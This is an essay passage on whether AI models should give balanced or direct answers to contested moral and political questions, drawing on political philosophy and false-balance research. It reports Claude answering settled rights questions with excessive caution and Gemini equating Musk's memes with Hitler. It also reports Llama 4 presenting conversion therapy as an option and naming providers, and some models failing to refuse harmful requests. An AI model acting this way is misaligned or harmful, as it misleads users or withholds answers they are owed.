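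John Rawls argued from the nature of political power instead. He held that a state uses its power properly only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse. People debating those essentials should therefore offer "public reasons", which don't depend on one religion or philosophy of life. A Catholic legislator could defend a law by its effects on children, but not by papal teaching alone. Bruce Ackerman proposed a similar rule for conversation, under which anyone who holds power must justify it to whoever asks, without claiming that their own view of the good life is better than the questioner's.

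Larmore (1999), in *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism*, argues that the powerful should accept such limits because we owe it to people as beings who can think and act on reasons. If we use threats alone to make people obey rules they have no reason to accept, we treat them merely as means. Larmore criticises Rawls and Jürgen Habermas for presenting the search for agreement as if it needed no moral foundation. In his view, respect for persons is the reason for seeking agreement, so it is not one of the things the search settles.

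All of this concerns coercion, which limits what it can show about AI. Larmore requires reasonable agreement for rules the state may enforce, but not for standards we use only to judge people. He even believes we may judge others by standards they would reject. A liberal of this kind could say flatly that abortion is wrong, or that it isn't, and still oppose making that opinion law. The case for a model withholding its verdict therefore needs other support.

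Patten's argument from fairness transfers somewhat better. In his example, a town spends everyone's taxes on a lacrosse facility and builds nothing comparable for other interests. Residents who don't care for lacrosse lose resources they could have put towards their own aims, and so lose a "fair opportunity for self-determination". If large numbers of people depend on a few models, a model that promotes one group's aims looks a little like the lacrosse facility. But a user can change models more easily than a resident can stop paying taxes, and Patten thinks governments have a reason to be neutral that doesn't apply in the same way to individuals. Fisher and colleagues maintain that the principles also apply to private actors such as AI developers, and compare models with the media and universities. They also cite studies in which politically biased models changed users' opinions and decisions.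 Such influence is a reason for restraint even without coercion, but it could also lead someone who is confident of the truth to speak up.

### What the critics say

Joseph Raz's *The morality of freedom* (1986) discusses the impossibility of strict political neutrality. Raz took neutrality to mean helping or hindering the parties to a contest to an equal degree, which requires a baseline. A country that could sell food to both sides in a war and sells to neither has treated them alike, but the side short of food will say that the refusal helps its enemy. Withholding a verdict raises the same difficulty. A balanced answer on abortion hinders nobody when compared with silence, but it takes something away when compared with the answer a believer would have got from a priest.

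Raz also doubted that neutrality was desirable. Wall explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz* that Raz combined liberalism with perfectionism, the view that the state should actively promote the good of its subjects. According to *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz*, he prized autonomy but saw no value in using it to make evil choices, and he opposed using coercion to prevent victimless wrongs. A model's answer coerces nobody, so these views give it little reason not to recommend a better way of life. It could also recommend several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) points out that friendship and understanding may both be good without either ranking above the other. A perfectionist can therefore approve of many different lives while rejecting some.

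Perfectionists still have to say which lives are good, and Alasdair MacIntyre denied that anyone can do so from outside every tradition. In his account, standards for reasoning about justice develop within traditions, and liberalism, which set out to escape them, has become one itself, with its own authorities and its own idea of what counts as a reason. A balanced answer can show this when it lists a religious prohibition as one consideration among several, because a believer may hold that a divine command shouldn't be weighed against other considerations at all. Critics of MacIntyre, drawing on the philosopher Donald Davidson, reply that anyone who can translate another tradition's claims must already share many beliefs with it. This is a good answer to the worry that traditions can't argue with each other, but it doesn't provide the neutral position an evaluator would need to judge between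 them.

Michael Sandel criticised "bracketing", the practice of setting a moral question aside in order to agree on politics, because whether it is reasonable to set a question aside may depend on the answer. In their 1858 debates, Stephen Douglas wanted to leave slavery to each territory without judging whether it was wrong, and Abraham Lincoln replied that this made sense only to someone who didn't think slavery was a grave wrong. Sandel argued similarly about abortion. If a foetus has the moral status of a child, leaving the decision to each woman means tolerating the killing of children. The case for leaving it to her therefore assumes that a foetus doesn't have that status, or at least doesn't clearly have it.

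Taylor's *The Politics of Recognition* extends the criticism to whole cultures. Taylor traces the neutral state to Kant's idea that human dignity lies in the ability to work out a view of the good life for oneself. Quebec's governments instead treat the survival of French culture as a good to promote. They want to ensure that later generations go on identifying as French speakers, as well as keep French available to those who choose it. Taylor considers such a society liberal if it protects fundamental rights and respects people who don't share its goals. A balanced answer about restricting English on shop signs could give both positions equal space and still miss what many Quebeckers care about, because it leaves the matter to the reader's preference.

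Taylor's other example is the controversy over Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses*. Liberals sometimes offer the separation of religion and politics as common ground for all cultures. Taylor replies that mainstream Islam doesn't separate them in the Western way, which is a very broad generalisation, and that the separation itself grew out of Christianity. Taylor concludes that liberalism is "also a fighting creed", but doesn't ask liberals to give way. A norm can be partisan and still deserve support. Any liberalism has to draw a line somewhere, and Taylor draws one at incitement to assassination.

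Chantal Mouffe argues that procedures hide conflict without removing it. In her view, every political consensus excludes somebody, and calling the result reasonable makes the exclusion harder to contest. Rubrics for balance are open to this objection. OpenAI's rubric requires more than one side where several legitimate views exist, so a grader has to decide whose views are legitimate before measuring balance. Mouffe wanted opponents to confront each other openly as legitimate adversaries. A hedged answer that "views vary" clearly fails by that standard. A balanced answer that states each case sharply does better, unless it ends with a reassuring sentence about reasonable disagreement.

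### The argument in three steps

Much of this criticism comes down to a short argument:

1. To withhold a verdict on a question is to treat it as one for individuals to decide.
2. Some traditions deny that certain questions are for individuals to decide.
3. Therefore, withholding a verdict on those questions contradicts those traditions.

Premise 1 is the weak point. People withhold verdicts for many reasons. A pharmacist may decline to say whether contraception is sinful because they have no standing to say. A judge who declines a case because it belongs to another court is leaving the decision to that court, not to the parties. The balanced sample answer on the death penalty contains no claim about who should decide.

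Premise 1 is much more plausible when the speaker withholds a verdict out of respect for individual judgement. Anthropic gives this kind of reason when it says that people should reach their own conclusions, and an answer that ends with "ultimately, this is for you to decide" makes that reason explicit. A developer could weaken the objection by rewarding balance for a different reason, such as that models lack the standing to rule on religious questions, and by penalizing closing lines like that one.

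The phrase "for individuals to decide" can mean that nobody may impose an answer, that people have to make up their own minds, or that no answer is correct. Many devout people accept the first two claims about religion but reject the third, because they firmly believe that one faith is true. A model that gave balanced answers to every moral question might well leave the impression that no answer is correct, even though a single balanced answer doesn't imply this.

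Premise 2 is hard to dispute, at least for some traditions at some times. Mill described how the Catholic Church of his day let trusted clergy read heretical books to answer them, while lay people needed special permission and had to take doctrine on trust. Larmore accepts that some conceptions of the good reject respect for persons, and that many of these call for obedience to traditional authorities. But Larmore notes that reverence for tradition isn't inherently hostile to liberal ideals. And if a tradition reserves a question for its own authorities, a chatbot has no authority under that tradition to answer it. A believer might dislike a balanced answer but object even more to a ruling from an AI model, and want the model to report what the authorities teach instead.

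With premise 1 narrowed, the argument still shows that a developer takes a position when it rewards balance out of respect for individual judgement. Some traditions reject that position on the questions they reserve. But it doesn't follow that any other kind of answer would be more neutral.

### Liberal replies

Liberals can accept that conclusion and say that unequal effects are irrelevant. If a developer rewards balance for a reason that doesn't rank ways of life, the policy is neutral in its justification, whatever its effects on particular traditions. Wanting customers of every persuasion to trust the product would be such a reason. Wanting people to think for themselves is a more doubtful one, because the traditions disagree about the value of thinking for oneself. Patten's example of the official church also shows that a neutral justification can support very unequal treatment.

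Patten treats neutrality as a "downstream" value, which rests on other values that need not be neutral. For example, the United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden. *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* describes Larmore's reading of Mill in similar terms, with principles that are neutral at a first level but not at a second. For Patten, the underlying value is a fair opportunity for self-determination. The state therefore owes no neutrality to a way of life that would deny others the same opportunity, and even where it has a reason to be neutral, weightier reasons can prevail. This defence of even-handedness is coherent, but it treats even-handedness as a moral position.

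People might also accept a minimal procedure for different reasons, which Rawls called an "overlapping consensus". Ackerman thought people could come to accept neutral dialogue because they doubt moral knowledge, respect autonomy or distrust power. Larmore adds that respect for persons is compatible with valuing belonging and inherited faith above critical reflection. So a Catholic might accept balanced answers because they think faith must be free, and a sceptic because they think nobody knows the truth. But Larmore acknowledges that someone can reason well and in good faith and still reject respect for persons. Liberalism therefore appeals only to people who hold that principle, and how many do is an empirical question.

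A principle can be true even if only some people accept it. Larmore (2005), in *Respect for Persons*, separates universal validity from universal accessibility, since a value may be valid everywhere even if people need a particular history to appreciate it. Raz, in *Multiculturalism*, makes the weaker claim that political philosophy is valid, if at all, for present conditions and similar ones. If Larmore is right, the liberal-procedural norm could be culturally specific in origin and still correct. Even then, an evaluator that applied it would serve some people's preferences better than others'.

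The remaining reply compares neutrality with the alternative. Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality* argues that on disputes such as abortion, the alternative is for the state to back one side by force, which leads to conflict and oppression. A model's verdict involves no force, but it contradicts everyone who holds the opposite view. To see whether it contradicts more people than a balanced answer does, suppose a society contains four groups, and the balanced answer ends by telling readers to decide for themselves.

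| Group | View of abortion | Who should settle it | Verdict: "wrong" | Verdict: "permissible" | Balanced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong | An authority | Agrees | Contradicts | Contradicts |
| B | Wrong | Each person | Agrees | Contradicts | Compatible |
| C | Permissible | Each person | Contradicts | Agrees | Compatible |
| D | Permissible | An authority | Contradicts | Agrees | Contradicts |

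Each answer contradicts two groups, so the result depends on their sizes. Writing $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ for the groups' shares of the population, the balanced answer contradicts $a + d$, against $c + d$ for the verdict "wrong" and $a + b$ for "permissible". It contradicts the fewest people only if

$$a < c \quad \text{and} \quad d < b.$$

With shares of 10%, 35%, 45% and 10%, the balanced answer contradicts 20% of people, the verdict "wrong" contradicts 55%, and the opposite verdict contradicts 45%. In a more devout society with shares of 60%, 10%, 20% and 10%, the balanced answer contradicts 70% and the verdict "wrong" only 30%. If departing further from neutrality means contradicting more people, then taking sides departs further than balance does in some populations but not in others.

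Liberals have a good reason to reject that measure. As Taylor describes their view, a society that officially adopts the majority's idea of virtue tells the minority that its own is worth less. Neutrality is meant to protect people like the 30% in the devout society. The count also ignores how much each contradiction matters. Someone in group A may be only irritated to hear "decide for yourself" but deeply offended to hear that abortion is permissible. Even so, the count shows that the comparison needs facts about what people believe, including who they think should decide. The count also leaves out the option of giving each person a different verdict, which a model can do easily but a state rarely can.

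### From the neutral state to the neutral model

Fisher and colleagues agree with the critics that neutrality is impossible, but largely agree with the liberals that it is worth pursuing. They give several reasons for thinking it impossible. The idea of neutrality itself affirms values such as tolerance and civility. There is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are political positions too. Doing nothing favours the stronger side. Nobody can confirm that an act was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. Models also learn from data that people have slanted, often unintentionally, and a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular answer.

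These reasons aren't equally strong. The point about inaction counts against neutrality of effect, which most liberals have already abandoned. The point about moderates counts against an answer that recommends a compromise, but a balanced answer can describe two positions without endorsing the middle. Uncertainty about consequences and intentions makes neutrality hard to verify but not impossible to achieve. The strongest reason is that neutrality affirms tolerance, and Patten and Larmore accept something very similar. Fisher and colleagues themselves grant that neutrality of justification may be possible for those who accept that it rests on particular values. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether something that rests on tolerance should still be called "neutral".

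They draw on Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight practical ways to approximate it. Three of these, refusal, avoidance and reasonable pluralism, apply to a single answer and were discussed above. The other five are described below.

| Approximation | What it requires | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Output transparency | A slanted answer carries a label describing its slant | The slant can still do harm |
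| Uniform neutrality | The model answers alike whoever is asking | It ignores individual needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own slant | It may reinforce users' biases |
| System transparency | The developer documents the model's overall slant | Users who know of a bias can still be influenced by it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different slants exist side by side | Contradictory answers can confuse people, and unsafe models may spread |

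Uniform and reflective neutrality are close to opposites. If $K$ and $L$ are two sets of facts about a user, such as living in a liberal or a conservative state, uniform neutrality requires a model $M$ to answer a question $x$ in nearly the same way for both:

$$M(x \mid K) \approx M(x \mid L)$$

Reflective neutrality instead gives each user $U_j$ a model $M_j$ that matches their views. This is the tailored verdict that the comparison above left out, and it would contradict nobody's opinion. Fisher and colleagues rate it well on usefulness and user control but badly on fairness, which they define as impartial treatment of all viewpoints. It might have passed if they had defined fairness as serving all users' preferences equally. Their definition therefore assumes part of the liberal answer. The objection that mirroring people cuts them off from opposing views is still serious, and Mill would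 have shared it.

To make systems more transparent, the team proposes a "political nutrition label" that would describe a model's leanings on several dimensions, such as economic and social issues, and the make-up of its training data and evaluation teams. They recommend separate labels for different countries and languages because a model's biases often vary between regions. Who should write the label remains an open question. Labelling a model "centrist" would require someone to define the political centre, which would bring back the problem the label was meant to avoid.

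Fisher and colleagues also tested how GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1, all now obsolete, approximated neutrality. They decided in advance which kind of answer each set of American-centred questions called for. They wanted direct answers to 44 questions about voting and to questions based on 48 statements of universal rights. They wanted the models to refuse 30 harmful requests, and to give either a pluralistic answer or a labelled opinion on 150 political questions, each phrased in 20 ways. For questions about 17 conspiracy theories, they wanted refusals only when the question was in bad faith.

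GPT-4o came closest to the intended behaviour. It gave pluralistic answers to 99.3% of the political questions, refused every harmful request and answered 88.6% of the voting questions directly. R1 took a side without labelling it on 20.8% of the political questions, and Llama on 8.1%. R1 also failed to refuse 83% of the harmful requests, and Llama 30%. GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, which may have helped its score. Two people checked 15 answers from each set, and agreement was only 75%, so small differences between models mean little.

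The results most relevant to the philosophical dispute come from questions based on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o answered 64.6% of these questions directly, whereas Claude presented several viewpoints on 68.8% and avoided another 16.7%. Fisher and colleagues treat Claude's responses as excessively cautious because they had classed these rights as needing no balance. An evaluator that rewarded balance on every moral question would have preferred Claude's answers. The Declaration includes a right to change one's religion, which some traditions deny. Requiring a direct answer about that right treats the question as settled, while requiring balance treats it as open, so neither requirement is neutral towards people who disagree about whether it is settled.

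## When does presenting both sides mislead?

A balanced answer can mislead readers about how evenly matched the sides of a dispute are, even if every sentence in it is true. This is usually called false balance, which means presenting positions as equally credible or legitimate when they are not. Research on it began with journalism, where reporters follow a norm much like the one some AI evaluators now reward.

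### Newspapers and the climate

In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined how the New York Times, Washington Post, Los Angeles Times and Wall Street Journal covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. They sampled 636 of 3,543 news articles, taking about every sixth one in date order. They classified how the articles covered whether human activity contributes to warming and what governments should do about it. They compared this coverage with the scientific consensus, mainly as reported by the United Nations' climate panel. They took the consensus to be that humans do contribute and that immediate, mandatory action is necessary.

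| Question | Articles | Roughly equal attention | Mostly with the consensus | Mostly against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do humans contribute? | 340 | 52.65% | 41.17% | 6.18% |
| What should governments do? | 367 | 78.20% | 10.63% | 11.17% |

Most of the 41.17% of articles that emphasised the human contribution also reported the sceptics' doubts. Boykoff and Boykoff thought that articles that did both came closest to the science. They objected to giving the two sides equal weight, which a newspaper could avoid while still reporting the sceptics' views.

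In 1988 and 1989 most articles emphasised the human contribution to global warming. Balanced coverage became common from 1990, as the issue grew more political and a small group of sceptics became regular sources. In 1995, for example, the Washington Post quoted a London weather forecaster who expected the greenhouse theory to look like the century's biggest scientific gaffe by 2000. Balanced coverage is common partly because a reporter with neither the time nor the training to check a claim can quote somebody who denies it instead.

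People with an interest in the outcome can exploit the habit of presenting both sides. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a leaked 1998 industry plan to recruit and train sceptical scientists, which would have measured success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. An AI evaluator that rewards any two-sided answer is open to a similar tactic, since anyone can publish material that creates a second side.

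The study has two weaknesses. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a blog post, accepts that the press had a false balance problem on the science, but objects that Boykoff and Boykoff conflated what the science says with what people ought to do. This seems right. Whether to make emission cuts mandatory depends on costs, fairness and freedom as well as physics, so the 78% is much weaker evidence of false balance than the 53%. The study also counted articles without measuring what readers concluded from them. An earlier post, Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), points to surveys in which the American public accepted the scientific consensus despite such coverage.

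### What balance does to readers

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested the effect on readers directly. Every participant was told exactly how expert opinion was divided, which made an effect hard to find. In three of the experiments, the experts were film critics. Participants saw a table of how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each of ten unnamed films had received, and estimated each film's overall score from 0 to 100. Critics had largely liked five of the films and were split or lukewarm on the other five. One group saw only the table, while a "balance" group also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, labelled as such.

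The balance group distinguished less sharply between good and mediocre films. The differences were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations in the three experiments, and the largest came when participants had to rate each excerpt and so had to read it. Judging from Koehler's published averages, the effect was small in raw terms, with the gap between good and mediocre films shrinking by 0.4 to 4.6 points on the 100-point scale.

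The effect on perceived agreement was much bigger. In the third experiment, participants' average rating of how far the critics agreed with one another was 3.63 with the table alone, 2.53 with the two opposing excerpts and 4.48 with two excerpts from typical reviews. The opposing excerpts thus lowered the rating by about one standard deviation compared with the table alone. Some of this drop may reflect the question's wording, because people who had just read pairs of clashing excerpts could reasonably say that the reviews of a film often disagreed. Still, participants could apparently use the numbers quite well for one purpose and form a different impression of the debate.

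Koehler then gave 402 people one of four statements about economics, along with the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. About 90% of the panel agreed with the statements about a carbon tax and surge pricing, but opinion was much more divided on those about robots and the minimum wage. Participants who also read one comment from each side perceived less agreement. They were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports a difference of about a third.

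Koehler suggests several reasons why two comments sway readers even when they have the full count. People find it hard to discount a piece of evidence even when they know that somebody picked it because it was unusual. Two opposing comments may also draw people's estimates towards an even split. A balanced AI answer with one paragraph per side usually contains no count, so its readers have less information to correct their impression than Koehler's participants had, though they can ask a follow-up question.

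Not every experiment has found such an effect. In one earlier experiment that Koehler reviews, pairs of conflicting articles raised perceived uncertainty on one scientific topic and lowered it on another. Koehler also measured only what participants thought the experts believed, which may differ from what the participants came to believe.

### Do statements about the evidence help?

Journalists usually propose weight-of-evidence reporting as the remedy. The reporter quotes both sides but also says where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies. Koehler's table was a very precise version of this, but it did not fully protect readers from being misled.

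In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2022) found that reading a contrarian view lowered participants' estimates of expert consensus, even when the consensus view appeared beside it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. Participants who then read a weight-of-evidence statement showed no such drop, and some of their estimates and beliefs moved closer to the consensus. According to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, Imundo and Rapp think such statements would let journalists include fringe voices without presenting a consensus as a controversy.

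The two sets of results are compatible. Everyone in Koehler's experiments had the count, and opposing comments still had an effect, but that effect might have been far larger without the count. It may also matter that Imundo and Rapp's statement came after the contrarian arguments, or that it put the conclusion in words, whereas Koehler's participants had to draw their own from a table.

Giving the stronger side more speakers seems to work less well than warning viewers about false balance. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, ran three laboratory experiments with 887 participants. Participants read about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine, then watched a mock television debate between advocates of vaccination and science deniers. Some saw three guests on each side, and others saw five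 advocates against one denier. They found no evidence that outnumbering the denier reduced the damage to viewers' attitudes and intentions. A short warning about false balance before the debate did reduce it, whether or not an advocate answered the denier. The participants were highly educated people, such as university students, so the results may not hold for everyone.

This suggests that an AI model should state explicitly how well the evidence supports each view. Giving the better-supported view three paragraphs and the other view one may do little to convey this. An evaluator that measured balance by the space each side received would therefore be checking the wrong thing, whether it rewarded equal or unequal space.

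### Facts, values and morals that only some societies regard as settled

These experiments all depend on the balanced version distorting a fact that is independent of the reader's values, such as a count of reviews or the state of climate science. The critique of balance is strongest for settled facts like these. If 97% of climate scientists attribute warming to human activity, an answer that gives readers the impression of an even split misinforms them, whatever they think about taxes or regulation.

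When a dispute is about values, such as whether a murderer deserves to die, no panel of experts can establish the answer, so presenting both sides evenly doesn't misreport a consensus. Boykoff and Boykoff quote the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who thought that giving equal weight to both sides' best arguments was a fundamental safeguard on political and social issues, and caused trouble only when reporters applied it to science. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* makes the same distinction for AI, recommending that a model describe the main perspectives and the trade-offs between them when a question depends on competing values, but say so when the evidence is overwhelming. An even survey of a dispute over values can still mislead if it describes one side badly or repeats a false claim that one side makes.

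Most contested questions involve both facts and values. The death penalty debate, for example, includes the factual question of whether executions deter murder and the moral question of whether retribution is just. A good answer would be balanced on the moral question and as definite on the factual one as the evidence allows. A developer could write different grading standards for different types of question, but a grader would often have to apply several of them to one answer.

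Other moral questions seem settled in one society but open, or settled the opposite way, in another. For example, dozens of countries let same-sex couples marry, and dozens of others make sex between them a crime. Suppose someone asks a model whether same-sex relationships are wrong, and it carefully surveys both positions. A reader in a society that accepts these relationships may object that the model has presented prejudice as a respectable opinion, while a reader in a society that condemns them may object that it has presented sin as a respectable opinion. Both complaints fit the definition of false balance equally well because the readers disagree about which positions are legitimate.

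A direct answer doesn't avoid the problem, because calling the matter settled, in either direction, is also a verdict that large populations reject.

A weight-of-evidence statement helps less with moral questions about same-sex relationships than with climate change. Suppose that 90% of people in one country approve of same-sex relationships and 10% do in another. An answer that suggests opinion is evenly split is wrong by 40 percentage points in both countries. A model can correct this by reporting the two figures, and it probably should. But while climate scientists' agreement is evidence about the climate because they have studied it, these figures are evidence of what each population thinks, and by themselves they give little reason to believe that either population is right.

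False balance can also occur on moral questions. Free Systems describes a February 2024 exchange in which a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini replied that both were bad and left the choice to the individual. Almost everyone can see that this answer is absurd, and it would still be absurd if some population disagreed. Someone who supports equal treatment for gay people can say the same about presenting both sides on gay relationships, and can add that having your own relationship debated is worse than hearing an opinion you dislike. That may well be a good argument for a direct answer, but it relies on people's moral views to persuade them, whereas the argument against false balance on climate change doesn't require moral agreement.

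### Meta's Llama 4 and "both sides"

Both kinds of argument appeared in a dispute over Meta's Llama 4 models in April 2025. In its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta wrote that all leading language models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and blamed the training data available on the internet. Its stated goal was to remove bias and ensure that Llama "can understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue". Meta wanted the model to answer questions, respond to differing viewpoints without judgment, and not favour some views over others.

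Meta also reported progress with Llama 4, which refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. Unequal refusals fell below 1% on a set of debated questions. On contentious topics, Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 and about as often as xAI's Grok. These figures don't measure how often the model presented both sides. In Anthropic's later test, most of Llama 4's answers did not acknowledge opposing views.

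Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) quotes Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, calling the move a "pretty blatant ideological play" to appeal to the Trump administration. That objection concerns Meta's motive, and an answer can be accurate whatever the motive behind it. Jesse Dodge of the Allen Institute for AI objected to Meta's boast about refusals, because Dodge considers refusals an important part of a usable model.

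In 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right*, Abeba Birhane, an adviser on AI accountability at the Mozilla Foundation, called it dangerous to sort scientific questions such as climate change or health into left and right. She compared the "both sides" approach to treating an anti-vaccine conspiracy theorist as equal to a doctor. In the same article, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, challenged Meta to write down which issues it thinks require both sides, how it decides, and whom it believes a one-sided answer harms.

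Birhane's objection holds for settled facts, but Meta wrote about "contentious" issues and "debated" topics, which need not include vaccine safety. Bender's challenge is harder to answer because the announcement doesn't define a contentious issue, and a topic can be contentious among voters but not among scientists. When 404 Media asked for comment, Meta referred it to the announcement and to two studies that placed language models on the left and libertarian side of a political map. The studies don't show which questions deserve two sides.

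The claim that models lean left needs qualifying. Axios cites university research from 2023 in which Llama gave the most right-wing authoritarian answers of the models tested. Attempts to make models unbiased could also make them less truthful. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on research in the field, infers this from work in which training models for truthfulness produced a left-leaning bias. If so, a developer who measured only political lean would not notice that a model had become less truthful.

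Jenni Olson of GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy organisation, explains in Tech Policy Press' *GLAAD maps where AI fails LGBTQ people and how to fix it* that GLAAD tested Meta's Llama 4 because the company's promise to present both sides seemed a red flag. According to Hotspots Magazine's *Meta's new AI sparks outrage over conversion therapy suggestion* (2025), the model told users in those tests that "some individuals explore" conversion therapy, meaning attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, and suggested providers. It added that the practice is controversial. A GLAAD spokesperson told Axios that equating "anti-LGBTQ junk-science with well-established facts" legitimises harmful falsehoods, and that all major medical, psychiatric and psychological organisations have condemned conversion therapy.

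This case is largely about facts. Whether conversion therapy works and whether it harms people have the same answers in every country, including those where most people disapprove of homosexuality. The disclaimer misleads because "controversial" suggests that the relevant experts are divided, whereas a weight-of-evidence statement would have made clear that the professional bodies reject the practice. A model could say this to a devout user without judging the morality of same-sex relationships.

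The case is more limited as evidence about balance as a training goal. GLAAD told Axios that the references appeared in some queries, which establishes that the failure happened but not how often. The episode also doesn't show that the "both sides" aim caused the failure, because that would require putting the same questions to a version of the model without the aim. More than a year later, GLAAD was still citing the case in *Build for Everyone* (2026), as Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (2026) notes. GLAAD's report argues that companies disclose too little about training data and bias mitigation for outsiders to tell whether newer models have fixed such problems.

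### Which questions do models answer plainly?

In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on where models take a side. They gave six models 160 prompts on ten topics, ranging from gravity to abortion, ten times each. Every prompt stated a user's belief and asked for a yes or no with a brief explanation. The team recorded when a model committed to neither answer.

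Non-committal answers were rare. No topic, model or setting produced more than 11%, and most produced none. Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and the Swiss model Apertus always answered yes or no. Gemini 3 Pro gave the most non-committal answers, at 7.6% when the prompt gave no further instruction. The tendency was clearest on abortion and LGBT rights. Adas and colleagues label these answers "balanced reasoning", but the category also includes hedges and refusals, so it doesn't show how many were balanced in the sense used here.

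The format explains much of the result, since the prompts required yes-or-no answers. In the tests by Fisher and colleagues described above, GPT-4o gave pluralistic answers to nearly all of the political questions. Models seem to readily drop balance when a user asks them to.

In half of the prompts, Adas and colleagues also told the model to focus on evidence that supported the user's view, or on evidence that challenged it. A model that gave the same answer regardless of the instruction would match it 50% of the time. The table shows how often the models matched it.

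| Topic | Answers that matched the instruction |
|---|---|
| Humans as the main cause of climate change | 62.7% |
| DNA as the carrier of genetic information | 62.9% |
| Equal rights for LGBT people | 63.1% |
| Gravity as the cause of falling | 68.0% |
| Angles of a triangle | 75.0% |
| Averroes as the greatest philosopher | 75.0% |
| World War II as a justified conflict | 76.7% |
| Abortion as totally justified or unjustified | 78.5% |
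| A ban on freedom of speech | 80.6% |
| The French Revolution as harmful | 84.4% |

The answers on LGBT rights were about as hard to shift as those on DNA and climate change, while the answers on abortion moved much more. Non-committal answers lower the figure for LGBT rights, but even if they made up the full 11%, excluding them would raise it only to about 71%. So these models usually answered the equal-rights question as they answered questions of fact, and occasionally declined to answer it. Many people would welcome that, and for people in societies that deny such rights it is the kind of verdict discussed above. The answers to the triangle question are a reason not to read too much into the order, since some models justified a "no" by appealing to curved geometries. The prompts asked about rights, and a model might be less firm about the morality of relationships.

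### Who accepts the critique?

People disagree about whether every side always deserves equal coverage. In 2022, the Pew Research Center asked 11,889 American journalists and 9,388 American adults to choose between the statements that journalists should always strive to give every side equal coverage and that every side does not always deserve it. *U.S. journalists differ from the public in their views of 'bothsidesism'* reports that 55% of the journalists, but only 22% of the public, said every side does not always deserve equal coverage.

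| Group of US adults | Journalists should always strive for equal coverage |
|---|---|
| All | 76% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 87% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 68% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 71% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 74% |
| Aged 50 and over | 81% |
| Little or no trust in news organisations | 84% |
| A great deal or fair amount of trust | 66% |

Support for equal coverage differs by 19 points between parties and 10 points between age groups, but a clear majority in every group favors it. The journalists differed more among themselves. Among those whose outlets have left-leaning audiences, 69% said that not every side always deserves equal coverage, compared with 42% of those with right-leaning audiences. So did 63% of journalists under 30, while those aged 50 and over were evenly split.

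Given the link with trust, the critique may not persuade its intended audience. Someone has to decide which side doesn't deserve equal coverage, and people who distrust the news are the least willing to leave that decision to journalists. Users who distrust AI companies might react the same way to a model that declares a question settled. But Pew didn't ask about AI, and its findings don't show whether raters mark down an answer simply because it includes the other side.

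Pew's wording probably also makes the disagreement look larger than it is. The Dispatch points out that "equal" and "always" complicate the choice, since a person can believe every side deserves representation without believing a fringe candidate deserves as many words as the main contenders. The question also doesn't separate facts from values. A Republican thinking of tax policy and a Democrat thinking of vaccines could have given opposite answers while agreeing about how a newspaper should cover both.

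## How do people on opposing sides of an issue rate balanced answers?

People can support equal coverage in principle, as most Americans in Pew's survey did, and still dislike the result on an issue they care about. Stray and colleagues tested this with PARETO, a dataset of 208,152 ratings of AI answers by the 7,434 American participants mentioned earlier. On average, people on opposing sides of an issue liked balanced answers about equally, and only a little less than answers that argued for their own side. But on a few issues, especially abortion, one side liked balanced answers much less.

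### Maximum equal approval

Most tests of political bias check the text of an answer for slant. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposed asking readers instead. A researcher would survey people on each side of a dispute and find the answers that equal shares of both sides say fairly represent their view alongside others. Of these, the neutral answer is the one with the highest share. Stray took the idea from Wikipedia, whose editors try to describe a dispute so that all the main parties accept the account of their own position, even if they disagree with each other.

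The 2026 study turns this idea, called maximum equal approval, into a formula. Let $s_1(x,y)$ and $s_2(x,y)$ be the two sides' average approval of an answer $y$ to a question $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer lies on the Pareto frontier, written $\mathcal{P}(x)$, if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier for which the two sides' approval differs least:

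$$y^*_x = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}(x)} \big|\,s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y)\,\big|$$

Both conditions matter. If both sides rated a refusal 0.2, their approval would be equal, but the refusal would be off the frontier as long as some other answer pleased both sides more. A speech for one side might be on the frontier, because that side likes no other answer more, but approval of it would be very unequal. Along the frontier, one side's approval can rise only if the other's falls. So if the frontier is continuous and each side has some answers it likes more than the other side does, the two sides' approval is equal at exactly one point on the frontier.

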